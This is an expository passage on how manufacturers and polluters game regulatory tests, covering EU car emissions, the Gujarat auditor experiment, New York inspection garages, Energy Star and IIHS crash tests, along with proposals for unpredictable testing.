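In 2017 the EU also began to replace the old laboratory cycle for fuel consumption and CO2 with the WLTP. The new cycle is longer and faster and accounts for optional equipment. But it is still a published laboratory cycle, and cars do not have to meet a separate CO2 limit on the road.

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. According to the EEA, the EU's environment agency, manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or at dealerships, and since 2023 inspectors have also collected them at periodic roadworthiness tests. The meters provide far more data than drivers' fuel logs and fuel cards because they cover millions of cars and don't depend on drivers to keep records.

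Petrol cars emitted 23.7 percent more CO2 on the road than in the official test, and diesels 18.1 percent more, according to the European Commission's first results from the meters, reported by the motoring site CarExpert. The European Court of Auditors' figures were almost the same, at 23 and 18 percent, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024).

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analyse readings from about 8 million cars for the ICCT. The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, was 18 percent for 2021 registrations and 19 percent for 2023 registrations. This is about half the peak under the old cycle, so the better laboratory test helped. The one-point rise may not mean much, because the data covered 41 percent of the 2021 cars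 but only 13 percent of the 2023 cars. But drivers' own records on a German website also show the gap growing slowly, from a lower level.

The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for longer trips. Díaz and colleagues found that CO2 emissions exceeded the official figure by 265 percent for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and by 401 percent for those registered in 2023. The 2023 cars emitted about five times the official figure.

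Most of this gap comes from the utility factor, the share of driving that the official figure assumes is done on electricity. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre when it runs on its engine and nothing when it runs on its battery. If the utility factor is 80 percent, the official figure is 150 × 0.2, or 30 grams. If owners drive only 30 percent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 grams, three and a half times the official figure. Repeating the laboratory test would not reveal the error, because it is in the utility factor rather than the measurements.

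The newest figures are worse. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), covers 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. They emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test. The average combustion car emitted 169 grams on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less. T&E campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but its figures come from the official fuel meters.

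Manufacturers can profit from this formula without cheating. A bigger battery lets them claim a higher electric share for the car, whether or not the owner ever charges it. The EU began correcting the utility factor in 2025 and plans a second correction from 2027, which carmakers want to cancel. EU governments were due to debate the issue on October 12, 2026, and the European Parliament was due to vote in November.

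The plug-in hybrids also distort the average for all new cars. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average fell 28 percent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell 15 percent. Excluding fully electric and other zero-emission cars, the official average fell 16 percent and the real average only 1 percent.

### Was it the test or something else?

Within a few years, the emissions limit for diesels became stricter, the technology improved, Volkswagen's fraud made headlines, courts and governments took more interest, and on-road testing began. The evidence rules out some of these explanations for lower real emissions, at least as the main cause.

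A stricter limit can't explain the latest drop, because the laboratory limit was 80 milligrams both before and after the road test was introduced. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), a summary of roadside measurements across Europe, reports that emissions from new diesels had earlier risen for a long time even as limits tightened. The cut from 180 to 80 milligrams probably reduced emissions somewhat, since early Euro 6 diesels in Britain emitted about half as much as Euro 5 diesels, but they still far exceeded the limit.

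Cutting real emissions required technology that had been available for years. The most important device injects a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. In the Slovenian data, emissions from trucks and other goods vehicles began to fall with the standard that brought this device into wide use around 2012, though the sample was small. Emissions from diesel cars didn't fall comparably until the road test. A 2012 estimate put the cost of a complete Euro 6 exhaust treatment system at €1,300 to €1,750 per car, so manufacturers had a strong reason not to fit or fully use one while a cheaper design could pass.

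Publicity and enforcement are harder to rule out as causes. Governments ordered the recall of 8.5 million cars after the Volkswagen scandal, and early Euro 6 diesels in Slovenia were somewhat cleaner in 2023 than in 2017, which may be partly due to the recall repairs. But that improvement was small compared with the drop in emissions in the next generation of cars. Engineers may also have left a larger margin below the emissions limit in cars they were designing at the time because they feared prosecution.

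Diesels also fell from 44 percent of new cars in the EU in 2017 to 16 percent in 2024, according to ICCT's *European Vehicle Market Statistics 2025/26*. This reduces total pollution but doesn't by itself make each remaining diesel cleaner. It could lower average emissions per diesel if manufacturers dropped the cheapest models because they were too expensive to clean up. In that case, the road test would still be partly responsible for the lower average.

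CO2 provides a comparison, because the same companies sold these cars in the same years, under the same authorities and public scrutiny. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to meet a limit on the road, and they fell sharply. For CO2, there was only a better laboratory test, and the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions shrank but then began to grow again. This suggests that scrutiny alone wasn't enough. The comparison is imperfect, because a manufacturer can remove most nitrogen oxides by treating the exhaust, while cutting CO2 means burning less fuel, often in cars that buyers want to be larger and more powerful.

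The road test is therefore probably the main reason diesels became cleaner. It covered a much wider range of driving and made the details of each trip hard to predict, and the data can't separate the effects of these two changes. A longer list of laboratory tests might have covered some of that wider range, but it would not have made the tests hard to predict.

Real emissions began to fall before authorities had to test cars in use, while manufacturers were still paying technical services for approval tests, so a change of tester can't have been the main cause. But independent testers discovered that the old test was failing, and EU governments had discussed a road test for years before the scandal made them adopt one. Without independent measurements, nobody outside the industry could be confident that emissions really fell.

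### Where high emissions remain

On-road testing works less well outside the test's boundary conditions. For example, the Joint Research Centre's diesel switched off part of its emission control at high altitude. Older cars also commonly had problems in cold weather. IVL's *On-Road Emission Performance of Late Model Diesel and Gasoline Vehicles* reports that Euro 5 diesels emitted about 15 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel at 25 to 30°C and 20 to 25 grams at around 10°C. The newest diesels stayed clean in Krakow at a median temperature of about 6°C, but Nordic winters are much colder.

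Testing new cars also doesn't reduce emissions from cars already sold. The median diesel in the Slovenian sample still emitted 8.9 grams per kilogram in 2023, about ten times as much as the newest group, because so many older cars were in use. The dirtiest tenth of diesels produced 29 percent of all diesel cars' nitrogen oxides. Some of these cars may have broken parts, and others may have owners who disabled the emission controls to save on maintenance, but checking manufacturers more often won't fix either problem.

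Euro 7, which applies to new car models from November 29, 2026, will require cars to monitor their own exhaust emissions and to send their fuel readings to the manufacturer wirelessly. A monitor can record emissions on cold mornings, on steep climbs and in a car's tenth year, and it collects far more data than any testing programme. The Swedish agency's 54 road tests, at an hour and a half each, amount to about 80 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would exceed that in three months.

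But the manufacturer builds the monitor and writes its software. A company willing to falsify its emission controls could also falsify the monitor's readings, even though Euro 7 bans this, so someone else needs to check them. The Commission has proposed that every member state use roadside remote sensing to screen at least 30 percent of its vehicles, mainly to find defective ones. If officials compared these results with the cars' own data, they could identify models whose monitors reported clean exhaust while roadside instruments measured high emissions. The comparison would work for large groups of cars and for very dirty individual ones, but it would be much less useful for a car slightly over its limit, because the instruments in Krakow couldn't reliably detect emissions of twice the limit in a single pass.

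## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

European diesels became cleaner while carmakers were still hiring the laboratories that tested them. This doesn't settle whether the choice of tester matters, because nobody tried a different arrangement on some of the cars for comparison. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator let researchers make this comparison with factories.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

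In the mid-1990s the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

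The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a dishonest auditor. The rules already included Tirole's remedy of rotating supervisors, but auditors, plants and the board agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, or a little under $500, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had presumably stopped taking samples.

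### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to obtain an audit from a private firm. They put about half of these plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

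| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the auditor | The board, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

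College staff took the repeated readings, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they weren't competing with the auditors for customers.

A 20 percent rate of back-checks is more daunting for an auditor than for a manufacturer with a single product. An auditor who visits ten plants three times a year, with a 20 percent chance of a back-check on each visit, has about a one in 800 chance (0.8³⁰) of getting through the year without one.

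To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in it. The colleges found that 59 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while auditors had reported that only 7 percent did. Auditors had also placed 73 percent of the plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, the colleges would have found the same cluster below the limit. The auditors had apparently made up passing figures that were not low enough to attract attention.

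Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore wasn't due to more honest firms joining the trial.

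About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the extremely high readings from a few plants lowers the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

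The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities less than 10 percent of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70 percent of the time. A truthful audit was therefore likely to bring serious penalties only for extreme polluters.

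### Which of the four changes mattered?

The trial can't answer this, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not work alone:

- If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in work.
- If the regulator picks the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the measurements, the auditor has to skip some of them.
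- If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

The last problem would have been serious in Gujarat without back-checks. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but taking and analysing real samples added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. Auditors would have made more money by faking results.

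There is some evidence on two of the parts, the bonus for accuracy and the back-checks. At plants under the new system, reported pollution drifted downwards during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Auditors seem to have responded to the bonus, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old system also reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. This result is tentative, but it suggests that the risk of a back-check mattered even without a bonus.

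The evidence therefore supports combining assigned testers, adequate pay and checks on their work. There is much less evidence about reforms that change only who pays, such as the proposal to fund European type approval through a levy on new cars.

After the trial, the board adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, a research funder that had supported the study, the board's revised scheme of January 2015 called for random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic experts. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the colleges and auditors began to collude, and that a two-year trial was unlikely to detect this.

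### Why extra inspections did little

The same team ran a concurrent experiment in Gujarat with the board's own inspectors, whom plants neither choose nor pay. If independence were enough, more inspections should have reduced pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at a random group of plants raised compliance only slightly.

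The board had to spread the extra visits randomly across the group. Each plant received a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, according to J-PAL, a research centre based at MIT. Each plant could therefore expect an average of about three visits a year, regardless of how much it polluted.

When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the board punished severely. Using an economic model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

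Assigning auditors to plants at random helped in one experiment because a plant could not choose a lenient auditor. Choosing which plants to inspect at random wasted effort in the other, because inspectors visited many plants where they found nothing worth punishing. A regulator can therefore target most of its inspections at plants it suspects, and inspect a few others at random to check whether its suspicions are right.

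The 2018 study also found that the board had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This fits the audit trial, which gave the board more truthful readings from plants that its inspectors rarely visited.

### Garages that compete for customers

Cars in New York State must have regular emissions tests at private garages licensed by the state. The state sets the price (about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied), so a garage can't charge more for a lenient test. But drivers choose the garage, and many will also need repairs. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

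In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Because they couldn't observe cheating directly, they measured leniency by whether a station passed more cars than expected, after allowing for make, model, age, mileage, neighbourhood and year. They then counted the rival stations within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks.

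Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Areas with more competing stations might have had higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, so the researchers looked at groups that competition shouldn't affect. Some stations, such as those owned by a city government or a utility, test only their owner's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Nearby competitors also had almost no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.

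The researchers also compared older cars with newer ones, which were harder to cheat with. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the computer then marks some of its self-checks as incomplete. Cars up to model year 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, and later cars with only one. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points per rival garage and had almost no effect on the newer ones. This difference is hard to explain unless garages were manipulating tests.

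New stations, which most needed customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. Audits didn't eliminate the problem either. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences.

The stations that tested their owners' vehicles also had a failure rate about four percentage points higher than comparable public stations. Their vehicles may have been in worse condition, but an organisation has little reason to fake a result when it would only have to pay for a repair. An outside tester who wants repeat business can be less reliable than an in-house tester who has little to gain from a false pass.

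In Chile, the government has changed how many private inspection companies compete in each local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, find that misreporting appears as soon as there is any competition. Giving each market to a single company lowered approval rates and permanently reduced vehicle emissions. With a single company per market, companies can still compete for the right to serve it, but drivers can't take a failed car to a competitor.

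### Energy Star's imaginary products

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011, most manufacturers could obtain it by reporting their own figures. Investigators for GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) set up four fake companies and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. The program approved 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that it approved within 30 minutes. It rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

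Only four of the 20 applications required independent verification. The check worked in two of them, because the program required a particular firm that it had chosen itself. In another, the investigators got an air cleaner approved just by declaring that it met an ozone safety standard. Two cases are very few, but they are consistent with the Gujarat results.

The two agencies behind the label then made approval tougher, as Graham reported in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*. From 2011, a recognised laboratory had to test a product and an outside body had to certify the result before the manufacturer could use the label. This closes the gap that GAO exploited, since a laboratory can't test a product that doesn't exist, such as GAO's alarm clock. But manufacturers still choose the certifier from an approved list and pay it, so the certifier still has an incentive to be lenient.

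Later verification tests on real products can show whether labelled models meet the standard, but not how much the 2011 change improved them. The investigators tested the application process, not the appliances on sale, so the 15 approvals they obtained cannot serve as a baseline. They also did not examine the after-sale tests and competitor complaints that officials said kept manufacturers honest. In 2007, however, the EPA's inspector general had found no evidence that self-certification was effective.

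### Would public testers do any better?

One objection to taking the choice of tester away from manufacturers is that a government may lack the skill, speed or money to test products well. Earlier cases support this objection. The FAA had too few specialists to understand Boeing's flight-control software, and NHTSA's staff had no standard procedure for reviewing laboratory reports.

Public inspectors can still make a measurable difference. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* examines inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which assigned some of them at random. Over the next five years, inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer serious injuries and illnesses. The study estimates that OSHA's inspections could avert 66 percent more injuries, at no extra cost, if the agency chose workplaces better. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and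 Oliva, 2010) found that US plants cut their emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. This is weaker evidence because the inspections were not random, and inspected plants may differ from the rest.

The two studies show that ordinary inspectors with limited budgets can change what companies do, and that choosing the right targets can matter as much as having more staff. Neither study compares public inspectors with private ones.

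The evidence on speed is mixed. *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), a master's thesis on the Chilean inspections, found that competition made stations more lenient but also shortened inspection times. In the more recent study, Barahona and colleagues conclude that a single operator does not compromise service quality. Any delay must be weighed against the pollution from cars that should have failed. A delay of weeks for a new aircraft or car model would cost far more than a longer wait at a garage, and we can't estimate the length of such a delay from these studies.

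A regulator can control who does the testing without doing it itself. Gujarat's board had too few officers to audit every plant, and private firms continued to do the audits during the trial. The trial changed who assigned those firms, who paid them and who checked their work. The regulator needs enough expertise to set a realistic fee and interpret the back-checks, which is much less than it would need to run every test.

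### From small factories to large manufacturers

The plants in the Gujarat trial were small or medium-sized, with capital investment below about $2 million, and the New York garages served individual drivers. The same conflict of interest exists among much larger companies. European technical services depend on carmakers for their next contract, and Boeing employs the members of its delegated unit.

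Credit ratings provide evidence from large companies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Both findings resemble those from the garages, although a rating is partly a matter of opinion and no back-check shows which agency was right.

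It is less clear whether the Gujarat remedy would work for large manufacturers. Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable testers. The trial drew on about 40 audit firms, but only a few laboratories can run certain crash tests, and a carmaker would soon know all of them. Testers also need time to learn how complicated products work, so assigning a new tester every year could make testing less competent. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. That gives the tester and the manufacturer more time to start colluding, but the manufacturer still can't dismiss a strict tester.

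The sums in Gujarat were also small. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (roughly $350) more per audit than the least accurate. A manufacturer with a billion-dollar product could easily offer a tester more than that, perhaps as consulting work or a future job. A regulator would need to offer testers larger rewards, restrict their other work for the manufacturer and make losing accreditation a real threat.

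Bigger testing companies might have more to lose from a scandal and so be more careful. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors gives each one a stronger reason to protect its reputation, but they cite recent US history as evidence that this doesn't reliably keep reports accurate without oversight.

The Gujarat reform also addressed only invented or altered figures. An honest tester, assigned at random and paid from a central pool, would still have passed a Volkswagen on the standard test cycle.

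## Can a firm game a test that someone else runs?

Volkswagen needed illegal software to deceive an honest laboratory, but a company can also do well on an independent test without breaking any rule, by improving only what the test measures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, is about as independent of carmakers as a tester can be. It writes its own crash tests and runs them at its own facility. It buys the cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and manufacturers reimburse it for a car only if they requested a test outside the regular schedule. IIHS can't order a recall, but buyers consult its ratings, so manufacturers design vehicles with its tests in mind, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

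### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The crash resembles a front corner of the car hitting a tree, and it bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs an impact. At first only about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating, the best of four grades, and 40 percent earned a poor one, the worst, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating.

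IIHS engineers wanted to know whether the changes also protected the front passenger. They took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one did well enough for a good rating. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the structure into the occupant's space.

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles | Difference from the driver's side |
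|---|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson | Slightly more intrusion |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Almost none in the Encore's structure, slight in the CR-V, substantial in the CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | 10 inches more in the Rogue, substantial in the Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 | 13 inches more, and the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, the engineers saw that the RAV4 and Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side.

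Some of the differences have innocent explanations. Brackets for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and two identical crashes never give exactly the same result. Because the engineers chose cars that had already done well once, a few were likely to do slightly worse the second time. These explanations could account for the differences in the Tucson and CR-V, but they are unlikely to explain the 13-inch difference in the RAV4.

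A second comparison points to the manufacturers' incentives. The engineers also ran an older IIHS test, in which 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger side of a CR-V and a RAV4. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in countries that drive on the left already run this kind of crash on the right-hand side, so a company that sells worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 protected its passenger much worse in the small-overlap test, which only IIHS ran, and normally only on the driver's side.

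The carmakers had broken no rule, and IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. The ratings were accurate for drivers and misled only buyers who assumed they applied to the whole car, as many probably did.

IIHS announced in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger side, and it did so the following year. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the first results. All 13 cars had good driver-side ratings, but on the passenger side ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. IIHS had made a good or acceptable passenger rating a condition of its top award for 2018. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, though small SUVs aren't directly comparable with midsize cars. By March 2023 virtually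 every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

Ford did something similar with two versions of one truck. IIHS usually tests a model's most popular body style (*Test Vehicle Selection*, 2021). For the 2015 F-150 pickup, this was the crew cab, and Ford reinforced its front frame. Ford didn't reinforce the extended cab, which IIHS decided to test only after people asked whether it was as strong. The crew cab earned a good rating, but the extended cab earned a marginal one because its cabin collapsed around the driver (IIHS, 2015). Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the version that made up 83 percent of retail sales and would improve the others for 2016. The extended cab earned a good rating the next year, as Consumer Reports noted, and IIHS began testing two body styles of each large pickup.

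Buying from a dealer made no difference here, because every crew cab on the lot had the reinforcements. Market purchases catch golden samples, but they don't catch a design that is reinforced only where it will be tested.

A test that manufacturers know in advance can still save lives if it resembles real crashes. IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good in its small-overlap test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger, since federal records don't identify them separately. But the reduction for vehicles rated acceptable was 11 percent, so going from acceptable to good may have improved the rating without adding much protection.

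### Cleaner air one day in six

Polluters can exploit a known test date, much as carmakers exploited a known crash test. US counties must keep particulate pollution below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and its government can lose federal highway money. The factories don't control the monitors. State and local agencies operate them, and those agencies also have a stake in the results.

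Staff have to collect the monitors' filters and analyse them in a laboratory. Running a site every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with about $21,000 for one day in six. The EPA therefore allows many sites to use the cheaper schedule, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite to estimate pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air weaken sunlight. Zou compared readings from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites that followed the one-in-six schedule. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit the month before, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been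 clean.

Suppose a county's monitors recorded an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and the air was 7 percent dirtier on the five days between readings. The true average would be about 15.9. If the air were only 1.6 percent dirtier on those days, the true average would be 15.2. The schedule therefore matters mainly for counties near the limit, which are also the ones with a reason to exploit it.

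Satellite estimates can be badly wrong. The economist Meredith Fowlie described them to Undark's *To Skirt Air Pollution Oversight, States Can Play Hide and Seek* (2022) as "informed guesses". But random errors would blur a six-day pattern rather than create one. Weather and traffic don't explain it either, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn. Zou also checked three situations in which nobody had a reason to game the dates:

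- Sites that measured particles every day had no gap.
- Neither did more than 800 sites for hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same calendar but have no legal limits to enforce.
- At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on what would have been monitored days.

The evidence on who was responsible is less clear. When local governments expect bad air, they issue warnings asking residents to drive less, and they were 10 percent more likely to do so on monitored days. That is only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, too few to explain the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product factories were more likely to have large gaps. These factories typically run at about 60 percent of capacity, so they can shift production between days more easily than a power plant can. The link between these factories and large gaps is a correlation, and Zou did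 not observe any factory changing its schedule.

Officials may also game the placement of pollution monitors. Two economists told Undark that, according to satellite data, monitors in some counties were just outside the most polluted areas. The EPA disagreed and pointed to its siting guidelines. An Indiana official said that trees, buildings and a lack of electricity rule out some good locations.

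### Removing what the firm can predict

Toyota could predict which side of the car IIHS would hit, Ford which version it would buy, and polluters which day the monitor would run. Each suggests a different change to the test:

| What the firm can predict | How it can benefit | What the tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Improve the product only in those conditions | Vary speed, side, temperature or route |
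| Date | Behave well for the day | Draw dates at random and keep them secret |
| Unit or version | Prepare a golden sample or strengthen only the best-seller | Buy on the market and choose among all versions |
| A fixed list of test items | Neglect everything else | Rotate the items |
| No measurement after the test | Let performance slip in normal use | Measure products in use |

Random dates work only if firms can't deduce the remaining ones. If a monitor ran on one random day in every six-day block, a factory that saw it running could pollute freely until the next block. On average, the factory would know that 2.5 days in six were unmonitored, compared with five under the published calendar. If every day had its own one-in-six chance of being monitored, the factory could not rule out any day in advance, but the number of monitored days would vary, typically between 47 and 75 a year, which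 would complicate staffing. Zou adds that staff need some notice to handle the filters, and that a secret calendar might leak to local polluters.

More frequent checks can work almost as well as secret ones. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. But Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor, so doubling the frequency doesn't fully remove the problem.

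Rotation lets a regulator cover many requirements with few tests. Suppose it publishes ten kinds of crash that a car must withstand but doesn't reveal which ones it will test, and a carmaker prepares for only seven. If each test reliably exposes a weakness, the regulator catches the carmaker 30 percent of the time with one test drawn at random, and 71 percent of the time with three different tests (1 − 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8).

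IIHS changes its tests too, but openly and slowly. In 1995 it introduced a moderate-overlap test with a dummy only in the driver's seat, and in 2022 it added a dummy in the back seat (IIHS, 2025). The Hyundai Sonata then received the lowest rating in 2023, entirely because of the back seat. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hyundai has since added devices that tighten the rear seat belts at the start of a crash and loosen them slightly a moment later.

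Low scores on a new test don't prove that manufacturers gamed the old one, because the new test may be harder. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating in the institute's revised side test, which involves 82 percent more crash energy than the original. The passenger-side study is better evidence of gaming because the engineers changed little except the side of the vehicle they tested.

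Measurement in use leaves a firm the least room to prepare, but it can be slow. IIHS published its estimate of lives saved 11 years after it introduced the small-overlap test. Continuous monitors would leave no unmonitored days, but Zou projected that the fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035. The tester also needs a rule for missing data, or a firm can switch off the monitor when pollution is high. Zou told Resources for the Future that under the EPA's Acid Rain Program for power plants, if too many readings are missing, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent value, so a plant gains nothing by losing data.

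### What unpredictable tests cost

A manufacturer needs to know what the law demands before it designs a product. Strengthening a car's frame takes time and money, and a carmaker can't do it in time for a requirement it learns about only after failing the test. Advance notice also leads to improvements. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the passenger-side study, thought some manufacturers had improved their passenger airbags after the institute said only that it was considering a rating.

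Secret tests are also hard to contest. A company that fails under undisclosed conditions can't tell whether the laboratory made a mistake or an official chose harsh conditions because he disliked the company. A corrupt official can also sell secret details, such as the date of a visit, to a firm that plans to cheat.

Varied conditions make results noisier. In the earlier example, with a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a manufacturer designed for 90 to keep the risk of failure at about 2 percent. If changing conditions add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is about 11.2, and the manufacturer must design for about 78 to face the same risk. The regulator could instead average five tests, at five times the cost. Some of this scatter is real variation in emissions rather than error, because a car may pollute more on a steep road than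 on a flat one. A regulator that wants every trip to be clean should count the extra pollution against the car.

Varying the test from car to car would also make it harder for buyers to compare them. If IIHS crashed one car on the left at 40 mph and another on the right at 35, buyers couldn't tell from the results which was safer.

A fixed test is also easier to delegate to manufacturers. IIHS lacked the time to crash every car that might qualify for its 2018 award, so it let manufacturers with good driver-side ratings submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests, subject to occasional audits. IIHS still accepts some manufacturer tests, under rules set out in its *Verified Manufacturer Tests* (2024). This is possible only because manufacturers can follow the published procedure exactly, so a tester that keeps its conditions secret has to run the tests itself.

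### Combining a public standard with an unpredictable check

A regulator can publish the requirement without publishing the exact test. The law sets the required performance and the full range of conditions in which it applies, such as any frontal crash up to a certain speed, so manufacturers can test the whole range themselves. Once the design is final, the regulator draws the actual conditions, the version and the date by lot. Europe's on-road emissions test works partly like this, since the rules set limits on the trip but no two trips are the same.

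The regulator should record the draw in a form it can't alter later, so that a company can verify that it wasn't singled out. After the test, the regulator can release the conditions and raw data and let a different laboratory repeat the test under the same conditions. If the regulator uses the same draw for every product in that year's round, the results are also comparable.

The regulator can also keep a fixed test for the figures that buyers compare and use the varied test only to look for large discrepancies. A bad result under conditions outside the published range shouldn't count as a violation by itself, but it can justify an investigation, as in the EPA's special testing.

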